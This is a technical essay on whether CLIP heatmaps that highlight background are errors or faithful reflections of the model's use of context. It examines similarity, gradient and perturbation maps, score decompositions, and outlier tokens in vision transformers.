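# Whether CLIP heatmaps that highlight background are wrong or faithful to context use

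## What a CLIP heatmap claims and why background highlighting is disputed

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and people now use it to search image collections, classify photographs, and process images for many language models. The score alone doesn't show which parts of the image produced it, so researchers often draw a heatmap over the image to show them. CLIP's heatmaps are often hottest on the scenery around the object that the text names. Some researchers regard this background highlighting as a failure of explanation and have built methods to correct it. But CLIP may really rely on scenery, or it may keep information about the whole picture at background positions. In either case, the original heatmap could be accurate, and correcting it could obscure what CLIP used.

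### How CLIP arrives at a score

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each training step the encoders process a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768). Training pushes up the similarity of the N true pairings and pushes down that of the N² − N false ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

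s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v is the image embedding, t is the text embedding, and s is the CLIP score. To classify a photograph, a user writes one prompt per category ("A photo of a horse", "A photo of a cow") and picks the prompt with the highest score. Used this way, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. CLIP learns only from which text came with which image, without labels for where the horse is in a picture.

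Most of the heatmap research concerns versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes this design, which applies a transformer directly to a sequence of square image patches. In the common ViT-B/16 version, each patch is 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds one more vector, the class token, which does not correspond to any patch.

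The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer they exchange information by self-attention. The layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares token i's query with every token's key, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and uses the weights to mix the values:

output of token i = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

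The number d is the length of the key vectors, and the formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Because of attention, a patch token no longer describes only its own square after the first layer. A token in the corner of the picture can carry information about a horse in the middle.

A linear projection maps the class token's final state to the image embedding v. The final patch tokens are not used to compute the score, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP*.

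### Three ways to draw the map

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the model's decision than others. They add that this claim assumes the parts contribute independently of one another. Self-attention gives some reason to doubt that assumption for CLIP, because it works by having tokens alter one another. Researchers still draw heatmaps for CLIP, and most fall into three families that support the claim in quite different ways.

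The simplest CLIP heatmap is the patch-text similarity map. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced the class token in the score formula with each final patch token pⱼ, so that patch j receives the value cos(pⱼ, t). This requires only one forward pass of the model. They then enlarged the grid to the size of the image and rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1. Because of this rescaling, the patches with the highest and lowest values always appear at opposite ends of the colour scale, even if their raw similarities barely differ. A more serious concern is that the map shows where the final patch tokens resemble the text, but the score does not use those tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore object that the features it picks out are "not necessarily used in the final prediction".

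Gradient-weighted maps use the gradient of the image-text similarity score. The plain version, which appears in *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), gives each pixel a value for how much a small change there would alter the score. Grad-CAM, an older method from image classification, takes a grid of features from inside the network, weights each feature channel by the gradient of the score, and adds the channels up. For CLIP, it has to use the second-to-last layer because the final patch tokens receive no gradient. Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses the value vectors inside the attention layers, which do feed the class token. All of these methods measure sensitivity to small changes in the actual picture, so they don't directly measure the effect of a large change such as removing an entire field.

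To build a perturbation-based map, the researcher makes a large change by hiding a region, then runs the model again and records how far the score falls. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) first groups the patch tokens into clusters of similar content. It then blocks all attention to one cluster in every layer and takes the drop in the cosine as that cluster's importance. Blocking attention avoids a problem with cruder versions, which add new content to the picture when they paint a region black or fill it with noise.

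These three kinds of map show, respectively, which positions resemble the text, where the score is sensitive, and how much the score drops when a region is removed. They can differ on the same image without any of them being wrong. People disagree about background highlighting partly because they differ on which of these they think they are measuring.

### The horse and the field

Suppose CLIP gives a high score to a photograph of a horse in a green field, paired with the prompt "horse". In a typical case of background highlighting, the patch-text similarity map shows the grass and sky in red and the horse in blue. Most people would expect a map of that score to highlight the horse instead.

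Li and colleagues reported this pattern in 2022 for five versions of CLIP, two with convolutional image encoders (an older design) and three with vision transformers. In all five, average heat was higher off the object than on it. They traced the problem to pooling, which condenses many positions into one image embedding, and argued that it shifts object features onto the background and background features onto the object. They also tried a simple repair, subtracting the map from one, and the inverted map overlapped the object masks considerably better than the original.

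The same group, which calls the effect "opposite visualization", studied it again in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). This time they attributed it to self-attention, because they found that its query and key vectors link regions with different content. They also saw the effect in Grad-CAM maps, so it isn't limited to the similarity map. Their fix, CLIP Surgery, restructures the attention layers when drawing the map.

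Other researchers have since found the effect while working on different problems. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, wanted to speed up a larger vision-language model by discarding unneeded patch tokens. They ranked the 576 patch tokens of a bigger CLIP model by similarity to a phrase such as "the player wearing green cleats", and found that the patches on the player ranked near the bottom. *AnchorPrune* (2026) also selects tokens by reversed similarity, which works better than using unreversed similarity, but it explicitly does not claim that CLIP's similarity is "universally inverted". That caution seems right, because the effect is a strong tendency that individual images can depart from.

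The observation that CLIP heatmaps highlight background is well supported, but the judgment that they are wrong is less so. In 2022 Li and colleagues called the maps "erroneous" and "against human understanding", and in 2023 they wrote that the preference for background "contradicts human perception". Both criticisms compare the maps with what a person would have highlighted. The background highlighting was surprising because similar maps for conventional image classifiers tend to highlight the object, even though the training labels for those classifiers don't give its location either. But whether a map misdescribes CLIP depends on what affects CLIP's score, not on what a person expects, and neither criticism addresses what affects the score.

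### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, distinguish plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". These definitions also apply to CLIP heatmaps. A plausible heatmap highlights what people expect, usually the object, while a faithful one accurately shows what the score depends on.

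They conclude from this that people's judgments of how good an explanation looks cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human-supplied labels, such as a hand-drawn outline of the horse, cannot measure it either, because they record what the model *should* have used. They also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a map is, for which model and on which inputs. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, arguing that pursuing plausibility as a goal in AI explanations is itself an ethical issue, since a convincing explanation persuades whether or not it is true.

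A heatmap can look plausible without being faithful to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) tested several popular methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that explains what the network has learned should degrade as those weights are replaced. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation, a method known for crisp pictures of the object, produced nearly the same pictures even after the learned weights were gone. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, gave strikingly similar images, so viewers who liked these maps were responding to the outlines in the photograph.

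The opposite case also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier, of an older type unrelated to CLIP, that recognised horses well in a standard photo collection. In some pictures, its heatmap for "horse" highlighted the lower left corner, which contained no horse but did contain a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits showed that the heatmap was correct, although it looked absurd to a human. Without them it would have looked like a malfunction, and a researcher who "repaired" it to point at the horse would have hidden the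 classifier's reliance on the tag.

### What a hot background could mean

There are at least three explanations for why the heatmap colors the grass red in the horse image. An obvious test is to replace the background pixels and leave the horse unchanged. The score should then change much under only one of the three explanations.

On the **misreport** reading, the score depends on the horse and the map is wrong to highlight the background. If so, moving the horse from grass to a car park should barely change the score for "horse", even if the map had strongly highlighted the grass. The patch-text similarity map could easily be wrong in this way, because it is computed from tokens that the score ignores. In 2023, Li and colleagues also gave CLIP an empty text and got a similarity map much like the maps for real category names. Highlighting that appears without any prompt is unlikely to be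 about horses. Grad-CAM fits this reading less well. It uses the gradient of the score, yet on the vision transformers it also favoured the background, so it would have to fail for a different reason. Zhao and colleagues think it does fail, and suggest that the internal features of a vision transformer do not suit methods like Grad-CAM.

**Context use.** The grass really does raise the score, because horses and fields go together in the training data. Then the car park should lower the score, while a different meadow should change it much less. Agarwal and colleagues show a likely instance in which CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, and their perturbation map puts the importance on the surrounding water. They also find that such reliance accounts for a small part of CLIP's mistakes, about 9% of those on ImageNet, with confusion between similar-looking categories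 far more common. (That figure comes from comparing their own heatmaps with object masks, so it is only as good as the heatmaps. It also counts errors only, and the ouzel was a correct answer.)

Context use need not be a defect. Radford and colleagues note that the text paired with an image in CLIP's training data is usually a full sentence describing the picture and rarely a single word. If the caption is "a horse grazing in a field at dusk", an encoder that discarded the field and the dusk would do worse at picking the true caption out of 32,768. The one-word prompt "horse" is unusual by comparison, and whether it matters that the field still affects the match depends on the task. It probably does no harm when someone is looking for holiday photographs, but it might when the task is to spot a horse that has wandered onto a motorway. In that case, the user needs a heatmap that shows the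 dependence.

The network may use a patch of plain grass or sky to store information about the whole image. In a photo of a horse on grass, self-attention lets the network write a summary of the picture, including the horse, into a background token (a global token) and read it later. The token at that position then affects the score, but the patch's own pixels hardly do. If tarmac replaced the grass, the network could store the same summary there, so the score should stay roughly the same. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) report a similar effect in a vision transformer they trained on ImageNet labels. The patches whose tokens were most similar to the class token lay mainly in the background. Blanking out the half with the highest similarity in the input image did not reduce accuracy, but blanking out the low-similarity patches reduced it sharply.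 They conclude that information about the object had spread into the background during training. However, the model was not CLIP, and a sceptic could say the similarity map was simply wrong because it gave high values to places that do not matter.

In general, a highlighted background can mean that the model uses the background as context, that the heatmap is wrong, or that the model stores information from elsewhere in the image in its background tokens. Replacing the background pixels can reveal context use, because only then should the score depend much on what the background shows. The replacement needs some care, since a new background such as a car park adds its own content. The score can also change without changing the prediction, because grass may raise the scores for both "horse" and "cow". Pixel replacement can't separate the other two explanations, since both predict that the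 score will stay about the same. To separate them, an experimenter has to leave the image unchanged and alter the background token partway through the network, after it has had the chance to pick up information from elsewhere. If the score then falls, the model was using information at that position. The three explanations can also hold together, for different images or for different patches of the same image, and a heatmap could correctly show where the model keeps its information while misleading anyone who reads it as a claim about pixels.

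## Evidence from the arithmetic of the CLIP score

A vision-transformer CLIP computes its score from the class token alone. Replacing all 196 final patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 with random numbers would therefore leave the score unchanged, but it would turn the patch-text similarity map into noise.

*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues) notes that the gradient in the last layer is zero everywhere except at the class token, so Grad-CAM has to use the layer before it. The zero gradient also means that training never acted directly on the final patch tokens. Training shaped the last layer's weights for their effect on the class token, and their effect on the patch tokens is a by-product.

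Patches do affect the score, but one step earlier, when the class token attends to the patch tokens that enter the last layer. That step is simple enough to write down.

### Dividing the score among positions

Let x₀ be the class token as it enters the last layer, and x₁ to x₁₉₆ the patch tokens. Let aᵢ be the attention weight that the class token gives to token i. An output matrix converts each token's value vector into a vector uᵢ of the same length as the token. The class token then becomes

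x₀′ = x₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ

The term x₀ is the residual, the class token's earlier state, which the layer carries forward unchanged. Next, a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, adds another vector m. CLIP applies layer normalisation (LN), which brings the numbers in the vector to a standard spread, and multiplies the result by a projection matrix P:

v = P · LN(x₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ + m)

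If layer normalisation were a fixed multiplication, P could absorb it, and the CLIP score would split into separate terms:

s = (share of x₀) + (share of m) + Σᵢ cᵢ, with cᵢ = aᵢ (P uᵢ · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The contribution of position i, cᵢ, is large only if the class token gives that position a substantial weight aᵢ and the value there points in the direction of the text. (ViT-B/16 has twelve attention heads with separate weights, so the full contribution is a sum over heads.) The similarity map has no counterpart to aᵢ, so it would look the same even if the class token gave the grass no weight.

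Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector and divides by the standard deviation. Both depend on all the terms at once, so it is not a fixed multiplication. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, record the two numbers while the model runs and then treat them as constants. They share the leftover constant equally among the terms, so it doesn't affect which positions rank higher. With these numbers fixed, the sum is exact for that image, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a patch were hidden. Hiding a patch would change the standard deviation and the length of v. It would also change the weights of all the other patches, because the weights must sum to one. The score could therefore fall by more or less than cᵢ.

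The residual x₀ already contains what the class token read from the patches in earlier layers, so Gandelsman and colleagues extended the sum to every layer by repeating the same step. To see which terms matter, they replaced them with their average over many images and checked how well the model still classified, using OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. Averaging out the direct contributions of all the feed-forward networks lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 only from 70.2% to 67.0%. Averaging out the early attention layers also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically once the last four were included. A map based on the last layer alone is therefore incomplete, though one based on the last four covers most of what distinguishes one image from another.

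For their segmentation tests, they also subtract the average heatmap for all ImageNet class names. Grass that raises the score for every class equally then disappears from the map. The subtraction makes sense for classification, where only differences between classes matter, but the result is no longer a map of the CLIP score.

The most serious limit of a contribution map is that earlier layers mix information between patches. In ViT-B/16, a token has gone through eleven rounds of attention before it enters the last layer, so the information the class token receives from a grass position may have come from the horse. Gandelsman and colleagues analyse only direct effects on the output and acknowledge that leaving out indirect effects is a limitation. Even a perfect contribution map therefore shows the contributions of positions in the network, which correspond only loosely to regions of the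 photograph.

### Two models with the same similarity map

Take an image with just two patches, one on the object and one on the background. Suppose the final object token has a similarity of 0.10 to the text, and the final background token has 0.25. The similarity map highlights the background. Here are two models that could both produce this map, with each contribution written as attention weight times the value's alignment with the text:

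| Patch | Final-token similarity, both models | Contribution in model A | Contribution in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Background | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

The background supplies about 6% of what the two patches contribute in model A and about 86% in model B. Someone who read the similarity map as an explanation of the score would be badly wrong about A and roughly right about B, and they couldn't tell from the map which model they had.

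A network could behave like this even though the final patch tokens and the class token draw on the same value vectors, because each patch token mixes the values with its own attention weights and then adds its own residual. Suppose each patch attends equally to itself and to the other patch, and ignore normalisation. In model A, both patches receive 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275 from attention. Residuals of −0.175 on the object and −0.025 on the background then give 0.10 and 0.25. In model B, both receive 0.25, and residuals of −0.15 and 0 give the same result. The class token doesn't add the patches' residuals to its own state, so these residuals can make the map higher in one region even when the other contributes more to the score.

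Model B may not be using context, because its background token might hold information about the object. A similarity map is even less informative, since it doesn't show whether the class token reads from the background at all.

Real CLIP models look more like model A. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. In ViT-B/16, the match between the final patch tokens and the object's name was on average 0.042 lower inside the object's box than outside, and the best-matching patch lay inside the box only 19.9% of the time. For the patches' contributions to the class token in the last layer, the match was 0.275 higher inside the box, and the best-matching patch lay inside it 65.7% of the time. A larger model, ViT-L/14, showed the same reversal. The value vectors without the class token's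 attention weights showed no difference between inside and outside, so much of the difference in the contributions comes from those weights.

This is good evidence that an inverted similarity map can occur together with contributions that favour the object, in the same network and on the same images. It is weaker evidence that the background doesn't matter, because the figures are averages per patch and there is often more background than object. If a horse fills a fifth of the picture and grass fills the rest, the grass contributes more in total even if each horse patch contributes three times as much as a grass patch. Liu and colleagues compare features with text by cosine for whole boxes. If they do the same for single patches, the figures reflect the direction of each contribution but not its size.

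### How Grad-ECLIP departs from the decomposition

Zhao and colleagues start Grad-ECLIP from the same split of the class token into a residual and an attention output. They leave out the feed-forward term and treat the remaining steps as linear. Then, for each channel c of the attention output (each number in that vector), they compute the gradient of the CLIP score, w_c. It says how strongly a small increase in that channel would raise the score. With v_ic as channel c of patch i's value vector, the heat at patch i is

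Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic)

ReLU sets negative results to zero, so patches that lower the score vanish from the map.

If λᵢ were the attention weight aᵢ, this would be close to the positive part of cᵢ. Zhao and colleagues tried that, but CLIP's softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few positions, so the map looked much like a plot of the attention weights, with a few isolated hot spots. They instead use a "loosened" weight, which is the match between the class token's query and each key before the softmax, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

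The difference can be large. Suppose three patches have raw matches of 8, 6 and 2. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, so the second patch counts about a seventh as much as the first. The loosened weights are 1, 0.67 and 0, so it counts two-thirds as much. The loosened weights fill in the object and make the map more readable, but they also highlight patches that the class token hardly attends to, and the heat values no longer sum to any part of the score.

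To draw the Grad-ECLIP map, Zhao and colleagues run the attention layer with a single head instead of the original twelve. When they kept the separate heads, the map also highlighted some of the context around the object. They suggest that the softmax inside each head helps CLIP encode more context, and they prefer the single head because its map concentrates on the object named in the text. But CLIP computes its score with twelve heads, so if the extra highlighting reflected context that CLIP uses, the single-head map leaves it out. Grad-ECLIP does well in deletion and insertion tests, so it may still rank pixels usefully. However, its clean backgrounds are poor evidence that CLIP ignores the surroundings, because they depend partly on the choice to use a single head.

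### Why the similarity map comes out inverted

None of this explains why the final patch tokens favour the background. If training does not constrain them, one might expect them to show no consistent bias either way.

In 2022, Li and colleagues attributed the background highlighting to pooling. To test this, they froze CLIP and trained two new linear projections, one for images and one for text, on three million captioned images, changing the pooling method between runs. They scored the heatmaps by mSC, the average heat on the object minus the average heat off it, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score was −13.86 with attention pooling, −4.11 with average pooling, and +16.67 with max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each channel.

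Because the encoder was frozen, the experiment shows that CLIP's patch tokens contain enough information to locate objects, and that a suitable projection can extract it. It also isolates how pooling affects what a new projection learns. Average pooling sends a training signal through every patch token, but the map from that run was still slightly inverted, so the lack of direct training can't fully explain the inversion.

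It is less clear that CLIP's own pooling moved features from object to background, as they argue. For each of 512 channels, they found the position whose value was closest to the pooled value. They counted a shift when that position lay on the object under max pooling and on the background under attention pooling, or the reverse. For objects filling a quarter to three-quarters of the picture, about 248 channels shifted. But averaging alone can produce such a count. If a channel is 10 on one horse patch and 0 on three grass patches, the average is 2.5, and the closest value is a 0 on the grass. The method would record a shift to the background although no feature had moved.

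In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) trained a CLIP-like model with max pooling throughout. Compared with their class-token version, its mIoU on a standard segmentation benchmark rose from 17.5% to 50.8%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (46.0% against 45.3%). That agrees with the pooling account, but the new model also started from pretrained image and text encoders, while the comparison model started from random weights, so the gain can't all be credited to pooling. In a max-pooled model, the final patch features do enter the score, so a similarity map that highlights the object may well be faithful to that model. It doesn't follow that CLIP's map should look the same.

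In 2023, Li and colleagues attributed inverted maps to self-attention linking unlike regions. They say these links arise because CLIP computes queries and keys with different learned matrices from those it uses for values, and isn't trained on locations. To test this, they measured how much of the last layer's attention falls on the object. The share was low for the original attention and much higher when they compared value vectors with one another instead. However, they measured attention only from the token most similar to the text. In an inverted map, that token usually lies on the background, so it would not be surprising if it attended to other background regions. The measurement therefore partly assumes the inversion it is meant to explain. Their fix corrects the inversion, but it also changes other parts of the network, so its success doesn't show that attention is the cause.

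In earlier work, they replaced CLIP's image encoder with DINO, a vision transformer trained on images alone, whose attention follows objects much better. In the example they show, the similarity map still highlighted the background, which fits the attention account poorly.

Measurements inside the last layer also fit it poorly. Liu and colleagues compared patches inside and outside the object's box at each stage of the last layer of ViT-B/16. The output of the original query-key attention matched the text better inside the box, by 0.091. Adding the residual brought back the inversion, with patches outside the box matching better by 0.043, and the feed-forward network left this difference almost unchanged.

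Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, had already attributed the noise in CLIP's patch maps to the residual. On a segmentation benchmark, the attention output alone reached an mIoU of 11.6%, the residual alone 0.01%, and their sum 4.4%. They found that a few channels of the residual have very large values across the whole image, which dominate the cosine similarity and make the patches hard to tell apart. They argue that the earlier attention repairs worked partly by making the attention output larger relative to the residual. In ViT-L/14, where the residual is much larger, comparing queries with queries or keys with keys did worse than the original attention.

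I would not call the matter settled in favour of the residual, though.

The residual carries forward the output of earlier layers, including their attention, so links between unlike regions could still cause the reversal. Testing each part separately also can't show how much each contributes, because layer normalisation and the cosine are not additive. The residual alone shows a difference of only −0.013 between inside and outside, and the attention output shows +0.091, but adding the two outputs together gives −0.043. Finally, large channels shared by all patches would explain a flat or noisy map better than a consistently reversed one.

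These accounts are compatible. Training on a single image embedding leaves the final patch tokens largely unconstrained, and the similarity map becomes inverted when the residual is added in the last layer of a vision transformer. The accounts all explain the inversion without requiring the score to depend on the background, but they don't rule out that dependence.

### CLIP with a ResNet image encoder

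Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet, a convolutional network, and for these the arithmetic is different. The network ends in a grid of feature vectors. An attention-pooling layer averages them to make a class token, adds information about position, and performs one attention step, from which it keeps only the class token's output. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the image embedding as

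v = Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢʰ zᵢ Wʰ

Here zᵢ is the feature vector at position i, aᵢʰ is its weight in head h, and Wʰ combines that head's value and output matrices with the projection. The formula has no residual or feed-forward term, so the last spatial features enter the score directly. Once the lengths in the cosine are fixed, the score divides exactly among the terms. One term belongs to the class token, which is an average over all positions, so each position also contributes a little through that term.

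The gradient at the last convolutional layer isn't zero either, so Chen and colleagues could draw their ResNet maps from there. In one of their examples, a tennis scene, ScoreCAM highlighted both the racket and the court. ScoreCAM is an older method that weights each channel by CLIP's score for a masked copy of the image. Their own method keeps only the 300 channels with the largest gradients, out of 3,072, and narrowed the map to the racket. They count this as an improvement because the map fits the box around the racket. But we would also expect the court to be highlighted if CLIP used it as context, and comparing the map with the box can't show whether CLIP did.

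A similarity map still differs from a contribution map in a ResNet, because it leaves out the weights the class token gives to each position. The similarity map is also inverted. Li and colleagues (2022) measured an average mSC of −23.9 for ResNet-50 and −19.1 for ViT-B/16. The residual of a final transformer layer can't be the cause in a ResNet, because attention pooling adds no residual. The remaining possible causes are pooling and query-key attention. Results from a ResNet can't separate the two, because its pooling is a query-key attention step.

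The simpler formula doesn't solve the problem of mixing either, because by the last layer each position has already combined information from a wide area of the image. Each block of the ResNet ends in a ReLU, which is not linear, so Bu and Gandelsman can't extend the sum to earlier layers.

### Similarity maps as descriptions of tokens

If the final grass token has a cosine of 0.25 with "horse" and the final horse token has 0.10, a similarity map correctly shows that the grass token is closer to the text. But it is a mistake to present the map as an explanation of the score. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 when they described these similarities as CLIP's "raw predictions", although CLIP makes one prediction for an image and a text and none for individual patches.

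For some purposes, such as choosing which patch tokens to discard, as Lee and Choi did, what the tokens contain matters more than the score. The tokens do contain some information about the objects at their positions, but little of it is in a form that can be matched to text. Liu and colleagues averaged the final patch tokens inside an object's box and chose the category name that fitted best. With ViT-B/16, this was right 11.3% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing among COCO's 80 categories. The same procedure with contributions to the class token was right 43.1% of the time.

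As a description of the tokens, the inversion may also be a valid clue that grass tokens hold information about the horse. But that information could help the score only if it reached the class token from an earlier state of the grass tokens, rather than from the final state, which the map shows.

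## Evidence from inside the model on image-wide information in background tokens

If CLIP stores a summary of the horse in a grass token, that token is most likely an outlier, one of the few patch tokens in each image whose vectors are far longer than the rest. Outlier tokens usually fall on plain background, and the class token attends to them heavily.

### What outlier tokens hold

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied these tokens mainly in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text. They measured the norm, or vector length, of each final patch token and counted those above 150 as outliers. They chose this cutoff by hand because the norms fell into two separate groups. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens were outliers. These lay on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in uniform background and towards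 the edges of the image.

The original DINOv2 study used linear probes, simple models that predict something from a single token, to find out what the tokens contained. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the probes on other models, including OpenCLIP-B, and counted tokens with the top 2% of norms as outliers. The first two columns of figures below come from the DINOv2 study and the last two from the OpenCLIP replication. The two studies report reconstruction errors on different scales.

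| What the probe predicts | DINOv2, ordinary token | DINOv2, outlier | OpenCLIP-B, ordinary token | OpenCLIP-B, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| The token's exact position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Position (average error, in patches) | 0.79 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 6.38 |
| The patch's own pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | 573 | 984 |

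In OpenCLIP-B, a probe predicts the image's category better from an outlier token than from an ordinary token, but it recovers the pixels at the token's own position less well. A probe for position finds the exact patch slightly more often from outlier tokens, but its average error on them is worse than the 5.35 patches one would get by always guessing the centre.

The 69.5% is not far below the 75.8% that a probe reached with the class token. Since outliers favour plain, repetitive patches, much of that information probably came from elsewhere in the picture. But ordinary tokens reached 59.2%, so information about the category isn't confined to outliers. (Some of those ordinary tokens lie on the object itself, which makes their figure harder to interpret.)

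At two per cent of tokens, outliers would make up only about four of the 196 patches in ViT-B/16. Four patches could explain isolated hot spots on a heatmap, but not a map in which the whole field and sky are red. Stored image-wide information could explain that map only if ordinary background tokens held it too.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of information outliers hold. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) splits DINOv2's tokens into simpler features and finds that those of outlier tokens mostly concern background structure and texture. However, the features were labeled using a vision-language model's captions of the patches where each feature is strongest. Outliers sit on background, so these captions would mention background whatever the tokens stored. A check in CLIP's embedding space gave a similar grouping, which supports the finding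 somewhat. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) studies register tokens, extra tokens that take over the outliers' role, and finds that they encode the appearance of the whole scene. If CLIP's outliers do the same, a token on the grass might store "sunny meadow" rather than "horse". The score would then depend on context, though not on the context in that particular patch.

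Information about an object also remains at the object's own position. LLaVA 1.5, a chatbot that accepts images, passes CLIP's patch tokens to a language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced selected tokens with an average token and tested whether LLaVA could still identify an object. Replacing the tokens at the object's position significantly impaired identification, which suggests that the information is mostly there. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found, in three models, that replacing object tokens did far more damage than replacing the same number of random tokens. So a background token may hold a copy of information about the horse, but it is unlikely to hold the only copy.

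A probe can't show that CLIP uses the information it detects. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) gives an example in which patch tokens capture a bottle and a socket while the class token attends mainly to the table, and concludes that pooling loses information the patch tokens contain. An experimenter has to change the outlier tokens to learn whether the score depends on them.

### Moving and removing outlier tokens

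Darcet and colleagues trained new models with register tokens, which belong to no image patch and which the network discards at the end. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained this way, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 60.1%, against 59.9% without registers. CLIP evidently doesn't need outliers in background patches, but a retrained network might work differently from the original.

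Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, studied an existing OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 without retraining it. They found that outliers (here, tokens with norms above 75) appear after the feed-forward network in layer 6, and traced them to a small set of neurons, fewer than ten of which had consistently large activations in that layer. They could put outliers at any positions they chose, even in the shape of a heart, by copying each neuron's highest activation to those positions and setting that neuron to zero elsewhere.

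They then tried three changes. Moving the outliers to an extra token outside the image left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero, so that no outliers formed, reduced it to 55.6%. Keeping the neurons at zero but giving every attention head a constant key and value, averaged from the extra token over 1,000 images, brought accuracy back to 71.3%. This recovery suggests that the drop did not come from losing important information about each image stored in the outliers.

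An average over 1,000 images contains nothing specific to the image being processed, so the network depends on its outliers, but a constant value is enough for this task. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that the extreme values in a larger CLIP model stay about the same from image to image, and described them as biases, fixed terms that the network adds regardless of input. This is consistent with the probe results, since *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) finds that DINOv2's outliers look almost identical across images but still carry some information that depends on the image.

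However, Jiang and colleagues changed the network before the outliers formed, so later layers could have stored the same information elsewhere. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, saw a form of this substitution in CLIP ViT-L/14. The model normally has two or three outliers per image, and when they masked one, another token took its place. Masking the outliers before they formed did not affect performance, but masking them after they had formed, together with their potential substitutes, reduced it considerably.

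The effect reversed in the final layers. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outlier tokens with nearby ordinary ones, CLIP ranked the correct COCO image first for a caption 37.5% of the time, up from 35.3%. If the class token were collecting an important summary from the outliers at that stage, performance should have fallen. They think the outliers draw attention away from more informative patches. The drop in the middle layers is harder to interpret, because the masking removed both any stored information and the constant.

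The class token attends strongly to these tokens, but they add little to it, likely because their value vectors are small. Darcet and colleagues saw outliers clearly in OpenCLIP's keys and queries but not in its values, and Lu and colleagues found that the values of fully formed outliers are much smaller than average.

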